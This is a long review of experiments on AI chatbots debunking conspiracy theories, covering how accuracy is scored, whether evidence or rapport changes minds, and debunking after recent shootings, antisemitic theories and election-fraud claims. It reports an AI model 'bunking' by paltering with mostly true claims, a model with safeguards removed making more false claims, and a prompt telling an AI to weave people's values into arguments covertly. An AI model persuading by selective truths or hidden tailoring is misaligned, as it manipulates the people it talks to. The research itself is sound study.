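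A figure would be useful because small scoring errors matter a lot when few claims are false. Suppose the scorer marks 4.5% of claims as false. If it catches 90% of the false claims but also marks 3% of the true ones as false, the real share of false claims is about 1.7%. If it never marks a true claim as false but catches only half of the false ones, the real share is 9%. A scorer can agree well with human fact-checkers overall and still be off by this much. Comparisons between two sets of conversations are safer because the same scorer's errors probably affect both similarly.

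### How accurate the debunking was

The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than the one in the 2024 study. These are the results for the debunking conversations, from the July 2026 version of the paper.

| Model | Average score | Share scored false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 77.2 | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 87.0 | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o with a truth constraint | 89.9 | 4.0% |

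In the first two experiments, the researchers' prompt explicitly allowed the AI to invent evidence, even when it was debunking. Standard GPT-4o seems to have done so rarely, since replacing that permission with a truth constraint raised the average score by only 2.9 points.

These results bear on why GPT-4 Turbo was accurate in 2024. The two possible explanations are OpenAI's training and the fact that most of the theories were false. The research organisation FAR.AI had retrained the GPT-4o in the first row to refuse almost no requests, and its share of false claims was more than twice that of the standard model. This suggests that post-training (the further training that shapes how a finished language model behaves) affects accuracy, although the retraining might also have made the model worse at recalling facts, which FAR.AI had tried to avoid.

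The researchers also used the same web-searching scorer to rate the theories themselves. It classified 91% as false and 2% as true. Even the model without safeguards made false claims less than half as often when debunking as when bunking. So both explanations seem to be partly right.

### Why 99.2% and 87 are different measures

The 99.2% in 2024 and the 87.0 for standard GPT-4o measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that accuracy fell by 12 points. The first is the share of claims that a person put in the top category, and the second is an average of graded scores. An average of 87 could mean that every claim scored 87 for being right but slightly imprecise, in which case a fact-checker might rate them all true. It could also mean that 87 out of 100 claims scored 100 and the other 13 were false and scored 0.

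The actual results are closer to the first case. Even if the 4.5% of claims rated false had all scored 0, they would explain only about 4.5 of the 13 points between the average score and 100. The rest must come from claims that scored at least 40 but less than 100.

The share of false claims is a better basis for comparison, at 0% in 2024 and 4.5% for standard GPT-4o. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because if 4.5% of GPT-4 Turbo's claims had been false, a random sample of 128 would have contained no false ones only about 0.3% of the time. But the two checks used different models and checkers, chose conversations differently, and differed in whether the AI was allowed to invent evidence. Any of these differences could account for the gap. A fact-checker may also accept a rounded date or a simplified account that an automated scorer marks down. The comparison therefore doesn't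 establish that AI debunkers became less accurate between the two studies.

### What claim-by-claim checking misses

An AI might tell someone who doubts the official account of the Kennedy assassination that the Warren Commission concluded in 1964 that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone. That claim is true and would score well for accuracy, but it leaves out later disagreement. In 1979 a House of Representatives committee concluded that there had probably been a conspiracy, largely because of a sound recording, and in 1982 a panel of scientists rejected that evidence. Someone who hears only about the Warren Commission will get the right idea of where the evidence points but may wrongly think that official investigators always agreed.

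Checking claims one by one can also miss problems of selection and emphasis. If a believer offers three reasons and the AI answers the two weak ones at length, every claim in the answer can be true while the strongest reason goes unanswered. A checker who looks only at the AI's claims would not notice the omission. The 2024 fact-checker could rate individual claims as misleading, but those ratings don't show whether the AI left out something important.

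Overconfidence is even harder to detect with the automated method. An AI could make the same ten true statements and then conclude either that the theory is unlikely or that investigators have completely disproved it. Both responses might get the same score, because step 2 discards inferences. This matters most for unsettled theories, such as the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory.

Costello and colleagues recognise this limit. They distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion it supports, and suggest the two may be only weakly related. Their main evidence comes from bunking conversations, in which GPT-4o could raise belief in conspiracy theories using mostly accurate claims, a form of paltering. A debunker can also palter, but the damage is less obvious because the conclusion it argues for is usually true.

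Accuracy scores also don't measure tone. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study in which communication researchers Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. A false claim would therefore presumably do more harm in a friendly conversation than in a dry list, even though it would get the same score.

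Specialists could cover some of these gaps by reading whole conversations and noting what a fair account would have added. This would be slow and expensive, and they would sometimes disagree about what is fair. Claim-by-claim checking avoids most of those disagreements, which is a large part of its appeal.

### Why famous theories are an easy case

Much has been written about the Kennedy assassination, the moon landings and the attacks of 11 September, and journalists, engineers and official commissions have spent decades answering the standard arguments for conspiracy theories about them. When a participant mentions the missing stars in the Apollo photographs, the model doesn't need to work out an answer, because the correct one appears many times in the text it was trained on.

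Costello and colleagues quote a review by Hornsey and colleagues, which found that fears of ChatGPT producing plausible nonsense had not come true, at least for "high-profile and heavily discussed scientific issues". The 2024 fact-check was similarly limited to theories that enough participants shared to form a group, with Kennedy theories forming the largest.

The automated scores are better in this respect. In the 2026 study, about 47% of the participants' descriptions fitted none of the 18 common topics, and the researchers scored those conversations along with the rest. An average of 87 would be hard to reach if the AI were very inaccurate about everything unusual. But an unusual description isn't necessarily about an obscure subject, since someone might have an odd theory about a famous event. Comparing accuracy on heavily documented and barely documented theories would be more informative.

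Recent events are a harder test because a model without web search may have no information about them. Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that researchers have since used AI conversations to counter emerging conspiracy theories. Lower belief in such a theory would not show that the AI's claims were accurate, and those claims are hard to check when the first reports are incomplete or wrong. If the debunker and an automated scorer both search the web, they could rely on the same mistaken article, and the scorer could then rate a false claim as accurate.

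Local theories, such as Rosa's about the paint factory, can be harder still, even years later, because there may be no published investigation for the AI to draw on. An honest answer would mostly describe what nobody has investigated. If the AI instead made up a reassuring water test, the scorer might be unable to tell it from a real test that the county never put online, because there might be no record of either to find.

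## Whether evidence or rapport changes minds

Someone might rate their belief in a conspiracy theory lower because the AI was patient with them, or because a machine seems to have no agenda. If so, the AI could be equally persuasive with false claims, or with none, and checking whether its claims are true would reveal little about why it persuades people.

### Four explanations

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues distinguish several explanations of why debunking conversations work. They favour the explanation that people change their minds because the AI makes good arguments, offering relevant counterevidence and better explanations for whatever had convinced them. On this view, the AI's main advantage is how much it knows. A well-read sceptic might be able to discuss the collapse of the Twin Towers in detail, but would probably struggle if the next person brought up Princess Diana's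 car crash.

Alternatively, people may defer to the AI because they assume machines are more objective than people, which psychologists call the "machine heuristic". The researchers told participants in 2024 that the AI was neutral, which may have encouraged this assumption. But people can also judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a human's.

Rapport might also have helped reduce the conspiracy beliefs. In deep canvassing, campaigners have long, respectful conversations with voters, and the resulting changes in attitude are unusually durable. An AI can listen politely for as long as someone wants to talk, and feeling heard might make people less defensive.

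Part of the effect may come from how the researchers measured belief. Participants wrote out their evidence just before the first rating, which could have shifted that rating. The statement they rated often included some of that evidence too. A person who rates "NASA faked the moon landing, as the waving flag shows" might give a lower rating after learning why the flag seemed to wave, while remaining just as sure that the landing was faked.

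### Changing one thing at a time

To tell these explanations apart, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,290 American believers to eight versions of a conversation with GPT-4. The baseline version closely repeated the 2024 procedure, and each of the other seven changed one feature. If a feature contributes a lot to the effect, changing it should make the conversation much less persuasive.

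| Version | What changed | Fall in belief (points) | Difference from baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 | |
| Inform only | The AI aims to give accurate information, not to persuade | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Concise | The AI keeps its messages as short as possible | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Debate | Participants expect a debate with the AI | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
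| Openly persuasive | Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Bare theory | The rated sentence leaves out the participant's evidence | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| Rating first | Participants rate the theory before writing out their evidence | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| No facts | The AI must persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

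The differences in the last column are adjusted for people's starting beliefs, so they don't exactly match the raw falls. It's unclear why the baseline fall is smaller than the 17.9 points in Study 1 of 2024, but this doesn't affect the comparisons between versions, because people were randomly assigned to them.

In the inform-only version, the AI was asked to give accurate information about the evidence, explain why the main claims are true or false, and respond in detail to any claims the participant made. It was not asked to persuade anyone. Belief fell about as much as when the AI was trying to persuade.

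Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds, or presenting the exchange as a debate, made little difference. Both results count against the idea that people will listen only if they see the AI as impartial or the conversation as friendly. They are not decisive, because the instructions for both versions still described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental".

The two changes to the measurement did not shrink the effect either. If people had only been conceding particular points, their belief in the bare theory should have fallen less, but it fell by 13.3 points. If writing out their evidence lowered people's belief, the rating-first group should have shown a larger fall, because its members wrote between the two ratings.

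Only the no-facts version was clearly less effective. Its prompt barred the AI from using counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations or any other reason-based strategy, but told it to make clear that it thought the theory was false. The AI mostly used metaphors and appeals to feelings. It told someone who believed the Illuminati control the world that the world is more like a potluck dinner with thousands of uncoordinated guests, and the person's rating fell from 85 to 65. It asked someone who blamed the US government for the 11 September attacks to imagine the heartache of the victims' families, and that person's rating stayed at 60.

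Even the 3.8 points may overstate how well this approach works. Belief drifts down slightly without any debunking, by 1.4 points in the control group of the second experiment. Subtracting that drift leaves about 2.4 points for the no-facts version and 9.5 for the baseline. The AI also didn't always follow the ban. It made a fairly good argument to one participant by asking how a global group could keep secrets for centuries when a few friends struggle to keep one.

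### One message instead of a conversation

The second experiment tested whether the back-and-forth is necessary. It had 903 participants and used a newer model, GPT-5.2. One group had the usual three-round conversation, another read a single message that responded to the reasons they had given, and a control group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic.

Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 in the control group. Relative to the control group, the single message had about 79% of the conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%). The conversation was probably somewhat more effective, but most of its effect doesn't require a reply from the participant.

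More people dropped out of the conversation group (5.1%) than the single-message group (0.8%), which could have made the conversation look more effective than it was. When the researchers assumed that the dropouts' beliefs had not changed, the conversation's effect was still slightly larger (12.5 points, compared with 10.3 for the single message).

The give-and-take may not explain even the remaining fifth, because people in the full conversation also saw much more evidence: about 43 factual claims, compared with about 19 in the single message. A single message as long as the whole conversation would have been a cleaner test.

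### What the AI wrote

Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how heavily the AI's first message in each conversation relied on 16 persuasive strategies. They grouped strategies that tended to occur together into five families, including rapport, stories and what they called "Facts & Evidence".

Rated rapport was 1.4 standard deviations lower in the inform-only version than in the baseline, and 1.1 lower in the concise version, yet belief fell at least as much in both. In the no-facts version, rapport was about the same as in the baseline, but belief fell only about a third as much. Rapport therefore did not make up for the missing arguments, and removing much of it did not detectably weaken the effect. This is the best evidence against rapport as the explanation, because the researchers assigned the prompts at random.

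The researchers also used a statistical model to estimate how each family of strategies related to belief change when the others were held constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in the use of facts and evidence was associated with a 4.9-point larger drop in belief, and the same increase in citing sources and experts with a 3.2-point larger drop. The estimates for rapport, stories and appeals to empathy were close to zero.

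These estimates are correlations, since nobody randomly assigned how much evidence each message contained. The AI may have more evidence to offer against theories that are easier to give up. The model also makes a poor prediction for the no-facts version, which is the most important case. Based on the strategies the AI used there, the model predicts that this version would be about 16 points less effective than the baseline, which would mean that it strengthened people's beliefs. It was actually about 8 points less effective.

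The researchers used GPT-4.1 to extract factual claims from the AI's messages and another model to sort those claims by type.

| Version | Words per conversation | Claims | Specific, checkable claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,226 | 26.2 | 12.5 |
| Inform only | 1,340 | 33.2 | 17.7 |
| Concise | 588 | 17.7 | 7.9 |
| No facts | 829 | 7.1 | 0.7 |

The concise conversations had fewer words than the no-facts ones but more than ten times as many specific claims, so length doesn't explain why the no-facts version did badly.

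Across 1,963 conversations from both experiments, though, each additional specific claim was associated with almost no change in persuasion (−0.003 points, interval −0.10 to 0.09). Conversations were more persuasive when a larger share of the claims were inferences about what would follow if the theory were true, such as that thousands of people would have had to keep a secret for 50 years. They were less persuasive when a larger share were moral and political claims.

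"Facts" is a slightly misleading name for what the no-facts version lacked, because the "Facts & Evidence" family mainly covers giving alternative explanations, pointing out inconsistencies and contradicting specific claims. Within the baseline version, messages with more claims tended to score lower on this family. Some evidence seems necessary, but beyond that, answering the person's reasons well appears to matter more than the number of facts. This may be particular to conspiracy theories, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving many facts was the most effective strategy on political issues.

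Participants' own explanations are consistent with this. After the first experiment, the researchers asked people whose belief had fallen what had persuaded them, and asked everyone else why they were not persuaded. In the versions that allowed evidence, 34.5% of participants credited facts, logic or counterarguments, compared with 5.2% in the no-facts version. Few mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. Some of the unpersuaded complained that the AI gave no sources, and others rejected any AI as a source.

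People can be wrong about why they changed their minds, and it is more flattering to credit the facts than the AI's niceness. But the AI was also nice in the version without facts, where 24% complained that it was superficial or strayed off topic, compared with 4% in the other versions.

### Who people think they are talking to

If people defer to the AI because it is a machine, they should be harder to persuade when they think they are talking to a human. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this with 955 participants and GPT-4o in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They told some participants that the model was an AI and others that it was an expert, and varied whether it wrote in a casual, human-like tone.

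Boissin and colleagues found no significant differences between these conditions. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that belief fell by about 12 points for conspiracy theories and about 6 for other doubtful beliefs, such as unconventional theories of disease. Boissin told Dolan that a human with the same knowledge could probably have done about as well, but that people would find it extremely difficult to assemble so much information in real time.

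Many participants did not form the intended impression, which weakened the test. Only 45% of those in the expert condition later described their partner as human, and 21% suspected an AI. Averaging all participants together would have diluted any effect the label had on those who believed it.

A more recent experiment did find a difference between labelling the chatbot as human and labelling it as AI. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) studied 554 people, most of whom talked to a chatbot about a Covid-19 conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 12.9 points with the human label and 7.1 with the AI label, and it rose by 0.8 in the control group. The 5.9-point gap between the labels has an interval from 2.6 to 9.2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

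Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, the opposite of what the machine heuristic predicts. In a statistical model by Ballot and colleagues, perceived neutrality accounted for about 3.9 points of the roughly 6-point difference between the two groups. This estimate is correlational, so people might have judged their partner neutral because they already found it convincing.

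The two experiments had different results on whether the label matters. This might be because of the more explicit human label or the subject, since many people who doubt official accounts of Covid-19 may expect a chatbot to repeat them. Seeing the partner as an AI did not make it more persuasive in either experiment. If anything, the label made the AI in the health study less persuasive, though it still succeeded.

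Good arguments may not need a trusted source, but a reputation for bias can apparently make them less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), the stronger of two treatments lowered participants' ratings of the model's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations and made them slightly less willing to trust AI chatbots in general.

### Reflection without new facts

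One experiment seems to conflict with the idea that evidence is necessary. In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks to diminish conspiracy theory beliefs*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that used street epistemology, which involves asking people how they arrived at a belief and how reliable that method is, without arguing against the belief. The chatbot asked believers for their reasons and then for their reservations. Two other groups of believers wrote down either their reasons or their reservations, without a chatbot. Belief fell significantly in all three groups, although nobody gave them new facts.

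The falls did not differ significantly between people who talked to a chatbot and people who typed into an empty box. This is further evidence that conversation itself is not very important.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of reflection. It had no group that did nothing between the two ratings, and it selected people who had rated a theory at 6 or more out of 10, so some of the fall in belief is likely regression to the mean. Reflection had no significant effect among the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere. In the 2024 debunking experiments, by contrast, belief fell by about 9 points even among the most conspiracy-minded tenth.

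Reflecting on one's reasons doesn't explain why debunking works either. In *Just the Facts*, the control group also wrote out their reasons and rated their belief twice, and their ratings hardly changed. The experiment doesn't show how well asking people to examine their doubts would have worked, because the no-facts prompt banned critical thinking and so the AI could not ask such questions.

Meyer and colleagues also asked some participants to write down their reservations about ordinary statements, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Belief in these statements fell by about as much as belief in the conspiracy theories. A chatbot that only asks questions hardly ever makes a false claim, which they consider an advantage. But it seems to weaken whatever belief it asks about, so if someone misused it, or simply used it to ask about a true belief, it could make people's beliefs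 less accurate without saying anything false.

### How far the inference goes

The no-facts version removed facts, sources, logical argument and alternative explanations all at once, and with them most of the AI's engagement with what the participant had written. The drop in persuasion could be due to any of these losses, or to how strange it is for an AI to insist that a theory is false without explaining why. Costello and colleagues accept that "facts" here means several features that usually go together.

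The experiment also tested only one attempt at persuading without reasons. GPT-4's stories about treasure maps and magic tricks were not very good, and a gifted storyteller, or a friend who had once believed the same theory, might do much better. Taking the arguments away from this AI made it much less persuasive, but that doesn't rule out emotional appeals changing conspiracy beliefs.

The null results have a different weakness. With about 130 to 160 people in each altered version, the first experiment could reliably detect only large losses of around 6 or 7 points, more than half of the baseline effect. If friendliness accounted for a quarter of the effect, the experiment would probably have missed it. The researchers calculated that each of the six versions that used evidence was at least 97% likely to keep half or more of the baseline effect. That is good evidence that none of the removed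 features was essential, though some could still contribute to the effect.

Removing one feature at a time can also hide the effect of features that substitute for each other. Suppose people need some reason to keep reading, and either a friendly tone or the promise of a neutral AI is enough. Removing only one would then make no difference, but removing both might ruin the conversation. The inform-only version partly addresses this because it dropped both the aim of persuading and much of the rapport, but it still promised neutrality.

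All the evidence in these experiments was tailored to the person who received it. The single message and every successful version of the conversation answered the participant's own reasons. The researchers originally thought tailoring was why the AI did better than earlier debunking. This remains plausible, but testing it would require another group of participants who read a good general article about their conspiracy theory.

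### Beliefs that matter to people

If people cling to some beliefs because they need them or because their group holds them, debunking should fail when a belief is important to someone or when the people around them share it.

In the second experiment, the conversation lowered belief by 9.8 points relative to the control group among people who called the theory very or extremely important to their worldview. Among everyone else, the effect was 14.7 points. That difference could be due to chance, but one of the 2024 experiments found a similar and statistically significant pattern.

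The researchers also asked participants how many people close to them had said they agreed with the theory. In the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement, the conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points, compared with 13.2 across the whole sample. The single message lowered their belief by 3.9 points, which may be due to chance. A conversation might therefore be more useful than a single message for beliefs that friends and family share, but the experiment was too small to confirm that the two formats differ in this way.

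Costello and colleagues stress that the conversation still worked in these groups, and that agreement among friends and family did not significantly reduce its effect. But a non-significant result from a sample this small is weak evidence of no difference, and nearly all the estimates are in the same direction. Important and widely shared beliefs most likely do resist evidence, but only partly.

Even this may be too optimistic, because the question about friends and family measured how many of them agree, not what a participant would risk by disagreeing with them. Participants also gave their ratings in private, so lowering a rating didn't put any friendships at risk. Someone might lower their rating after a conversation with an AI and still tell their family that the moon landing was faked.

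The conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs even among people with below-average trust in AI, who should hardly have changed if believers dismissed the AI as part of the plot. Costello and colleagues combined the second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people. (The 2024 data here cover 2,055 people, against 2,044 in the corrected total, a difference too small to matter.) The effect was 10.7 points among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average, and 17.4 points among those one standard deviation above. Trust seems to help, though more trusting people may also differ in other ways.

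The conversations reduced belief about as much in people who had already heard many arguments against the theory as in those who had heard few. This suggests that the AI did more than tell people for the first time that counterarguments exist. The effect was smaller among people who had found earlier counterarguments weak. Some of them may hold beliefs that are closer to the truth, so the arguments against those beliefs really are weaker.

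In Study 1 from 2024, people who scored higher on open-minded thinking, meaning a willingness to revise beliefs in response to evidence, changed their minds more. But they answered those questions about 12 days after the conversation, so changing their minds might have made them feel more open-minded. The researchers ran most of these comparisons after seeing the data, which makes flukes more likely. For example, the effect was 8.3 points larger for women than for men in the second experiment, but the first experiment and both 2024 experiments showed no such difference.

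### Evidence that persuades need not be true

The most encouraging result for the accuracy of AI persuasion is that the inform-only version, which asked the AI for accurate information instead of persuasion, still changed minds on these topics. It was not detectably less persuasive, and the data make it unlikely that the change in instructions reduced the effect by more than about a third.

Whether evidence or rapport changes minds probably depends on which side the evidence favours. A web-searching model classified 70% of the theories in the first experiment as false or mostly false. For these theories, belief fell by 13.4 points in the baseline version and 2.9 in the no-facts version, a gap of more than 10 points, compared with about 7 in the full sample. Being allowed to use evidence seems to have helped the AI more when the evidence supported its position. If the AI had been arguing against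 something true, a request for accurate information might have removed most of its persuasiveness.

The experiments did not vary whether the evidence was true, and their count of claims included every factual statement "regardless of whether they are true or false". They show that people respond to evidence and arguments that seem relevant and credible, but most participants had no quick way to check whether the evidence was correct. For example, the AI claimed that, according to NIST, the US agency that investigated the collapse of the Twin Towers, the steel reached up to 1,000°C. A participant would have needed to look up NIST's report to find out whether that figure was for the steel or the air around it, and the claim would probably have been just as persuasive either way.

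## Results for other beliefs and for events still unfolding

Famous conspiracy theories are easy for an AI to debunk because so much has been written about them. If debunking depends on evidence, it should work much less well on a theory that is only days old.

### The first days after a shooting

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested debunking conversations soon after two shootings. A gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania on 13 July 2024, and another killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah on 10 September 2025. The tests took place within 11 days of the first shooting and 8 days of the second. Conspiracy theories had already spread by then. Within a week of the Trump shooting, half of a national sample had heard that it was staged, and 11% believed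 it.

The researchers analysed 472 people in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk experiment, all of whom had written something suggesting at least some suspicion of a conspiracy. Half were assigned to have a debunking conversation of at least five rounds with Google's Gemini, a quarter to debate cats and dogs with it, and a quarter to read a fact-checked list of 15 pieces of information about the event.

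Gemini's training had ended before each event, so the researchers put a summary of the news into its instructions. For the attempt on Trump, the summary covered confirmed facts, rumours that investigators or journalists had already refuted, and open questions such as the gunman's motive. The AI had no other source of information about the attempt, but in the Kirk experiment it could also search the web to verify facts.

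Debunking lowered the focal belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, relative to the control conversation. These reductions were 5.6 and 6.5 points larger than those from the fact list, so the list lowered the belief by only about one point. The effects did not reliably differ between Republicans and Democrats.

The 7-point effect is about half the effect for long-established theories in the 2024 experiments. That fits the idea that having a lot of evidence helps but isn't essential. The comparison is rough, though, because the later experiments used different models and included people who were only half suspicious. Most people also remained suspicious after the conversations, with average belief at about 74, compared with 81 in the control group.

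The advantage over the fact list probably arose because the list didn't answer people's suspicions, not because it was a list. It described what had happened but didn't argue against any particular theory, so someone who thought Israel had killed Kirk would have found nothing about that in it. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) compared formats more fairly by keeping the content the same. In the experiment, 5,432 registered voters received AI-written material before seeing real articles that spread election rumours. Some read a refutation of the rumours as an article, while others got the same content from a chatbot. The two formats reduced belief in the rumours about equally well, although only a tenth of the voters were assigned to articles, so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

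More people quit the debunking conversations than the other tasks, especially in the Trump experiment, where about 10% of suspicious participants left before the end. The researchers counted dropouts' beliefs as unchanged. They also calculated how far the results could shift under the least favourable assumptions about who dropped out. The Kirk results held under these assumptions. In the Trump experiment, the debunking conversation still outperformed the control conversation, but its advantage over the fact list became too uncertain to rely on.

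### Arguing from what nobody knows

To see how the AI argued, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o label the persuasive strategies in each sentence it wrote, and did the same for earlier conversations about long-established theories. In the Trump conversations, the share of sentences using facts and logic was 9.7 percentage points lower. Three other strategies were more common:

- stressing how much was still unknown (7.2 points higher)
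- pointing people towards credible sources (6.2 points higher)
- asking open questions, such as what evidence would change the person's mind (5.2 points higher)

More was known about Kirk's killer, and in conversations about him the AI argued much as it did about older conspiracy theories, but spent more time on the harm such theories do.

The AI's instructions for the Trump conversations were to encourage people to verify sources and avoid jumping to conclusions, so it may have been following those instructions rather than adapting to a lack of evidence. The strategy labels are also imperfect. When GPT-4o labeled a sentence as stressing the unknown, a majority of human raters agreed only half the time. The experiments also didn't randomly assign the strategies, so they don't show that caution was what persuaded people.

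Caution still matters for accuracy, because a speaker can be wrong about how much is known as well as about the facts. A week after the attempt on Trump's life, it was accurate to say that investigators had found no accomplice so far. Saying that the gunman acted alone would have overstated what was known, even if it was true.

The difference can be worked out. Let p be the probability of a plot before anyone looks for one, and d the chance that investigators would have exposed it by now if it existed. If they have found nothing, the probability becomes

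p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Suppose the initial probability of a plot is 30%. A week after the event, the chance that evidence of a real plot would have been found might be only 10%, so finding none lowers the probability of a plot to 28%. After ten years, that chance might be 90%, and finding none lowers the probability from 30% to 4%. "There is no evidence of a plot" is therefore a strong argument about an old event and a weak one about a new event, even when it is true of both. The weaker argument is still a fair reply to someone who is 80% sure of a plot, because that person has no good evidence either.

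The experiments did not always keep to this standard. The Trump instructions described the FBI's investigation as thorough, which was hard to know within days. One outcome measure was agreement that there were "hidden or undisclosed factors" behind the shooting, and debunking lowered it by about 7.6 points in both experiments. But according to the Kirk instructions, the authorities had not revealed details of the motive. Someone who agreed that there were undisclosed factors was arguably right, and the conversation may have weakened a reasonable belief.

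Debunking raised trust in the official explanation by 5.1 points after Kirk's death. It did not detectably raise trust after the assassination attempt on Trump, which makes sense because there was hardly an official explanation to trust at the time.

Costello and colleagues report no claim-by-claim check of what the AI wrote, but they did find that in 37 of the Kirk conversations, or roughly 4%, it wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been killed. Its instructions described his death in detail, but its older training apparently outweighed this new information. Few of these conversations were with people in the main analysis, and leaving them out changed no estimate by more than 0.12 points. Still, the AI got the most basic fact about the event wrong, and the researchers searched only for this error, so the rate of smaller errors is unknown.

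Debunking could also persuade people to doubt a real conspiracy, and no fact-check at the time could catch the mistake. The researchers hope that debunking would fail against a real conspiracy, at least where evidence of it is available, but in the conspiracy's first week that evidence would probably still be hidden.

### Later effects

The follow-up surveys asked about other theories, so they don't show whether the 7-point drops lasted. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors charged him with attempted assassination. Among the 270 suspicious participants who answered a new survey, those who had been through the debunking had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this second event would stay hidden from most people.

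The larger, preregistered Kirk follow-up was less encouraging. Researchers asked 872 returning participants about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. The earlier debunking made almost no difference to conspiracy beliefs about it (a fall of 0.5 points, with an interval from a 3.3-point fall to a 2.4-point rise). Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but after the researchers adjusted for who had come back, the difference shrank to 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. The evidence for a lasting general scepticism therefore comes mainly from the smaller study, which was not preregistered.

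### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Old theories have plenty of evidence against them, but they can still be hard to debunk because believers have a prejudice or a group loyalty to protect. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, published by the Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, is the best test of this. Its 1,224 participants had each given a rating above 50 to at least one of six antisemitic theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. After they described their belief and their evidence for it, one of three groups discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other two discussed working from home. One of those two then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

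Debunking lowered belief by 13.1 points relative to the unrelated conversation (interval 10.5 to 15.7) and by 9.3 points relative to the bare warning (6.4 to 12.1). The first figure is within the range of the 2024 experiments, so argument could still reduce these beliefs despite their hostility towards Jews. That hostility seemed to make the beliefs somewhat harder to change, since the effect was smaller among the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in the six theories overall, and among those who viewed Jews least favourably.

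Participants gave widely varied reasons for believing in the "Great Replacement", the theory that someone is deliberately replacing white populations. Of the claims they made in support of it, 60% came from only one person each. Someone writing a leaflet could not have anticipated most of these claims, but the experiment had no group that read a leaflet, so it doesn't show how much this would have weakened a leaflet's effect.

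Reducing belief in the theory did not make participants as a whole view Jews more favourably, but among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points relative to the control group.

The researchers contacted everyone again after about five weeks, and 896 people answered. In the debunking group, average belief fell from 82.3 to 67.4 immediately after the conversation and had risen to 70.3 by the follow-up, so about 80% of the fall remained. The researchers prefer a lower estimate of 49%, from a regression that uses each person's immediate change to predict their change a month later. They attribute the lower figure largely to the control group, whose belief also fell before the follow-up, narrowing the gap between the groups. By either estimate, the effect faded more than in the 2024 study, where belief hardly changed over the two months after the conversation.

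The study reports no check of Claude's accuracy. Claude was instructed to make the strongest case it could and to focus mostly on facts, but was not required to make only true claims.

### Election fraud

*Dialogues on Democracy* tested whether it helps to tailor arguments to a person's values as well as to their evidence. Before the 2024 election, 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election took part. In the information-tailored conversation, GPT-4 Turbo answered the person's own claims. In the values-tailored conversation, the model also received a summary of what the person cared about and instructions to work those values into its arguments without the person noticing.

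There was no sign that covertly using people's values made the AI more persuasive. In the first experiment, the information-tailored conversation lowered people's confidence in their own fraud claim by 4.1 points and the values-tailored one by 2.2, both relative to an AI that called the claim false but was barred from using evidence or reasoning. The difference between the two tailored versions could be due to chance. In the second experiment, which omitted the values-tailored version, the information-tailored one lowered confidence by 4.4 points relative to a chat about cats and dogs.

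These effects are small. In 2024 the same kind of conversation had lowered belief in election fraud by 10.6 points. The difference might be because the later participants came from a less attentive survey panel, or because they were all Republicans answering during a presidential campaign. The conversations did not detectably change confidence that votes in the coming election would be counted fairly.

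The supplement to *Dialogues on Democracy* also weakens the finding that belief fell most among the people who had been most certain of fraud. In its models, the effect of the conversations did not depend on how strongly people had believed in fraud beforehand. High ratings fall further in every group because of regression to the mean, so the method probably doesn't work especially well on the people who were most certain. The supplement contains no delayed follow-up and no check of the AI's accuracy.

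In *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, a much smaller study from a 2025 master's thesis, 25 adults talked to ChatGPT and ended with about the same views they had started with. That is too few people to detect an effect of 4 points, or even 10. According to the thesis, the model made unsupported claims.

A longer and more controlled treatment had more success. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues paid 871 conservative Republicans to take a course in the last four days before the 2024 election. Half studied about 24 short modules on election security and fraud claims, and the rest took a similar course on the three branches of government. An AI assistant could explain the material in both courses but wasn't there to argue, so the study tested the effect of facts more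 than AI persuasion.

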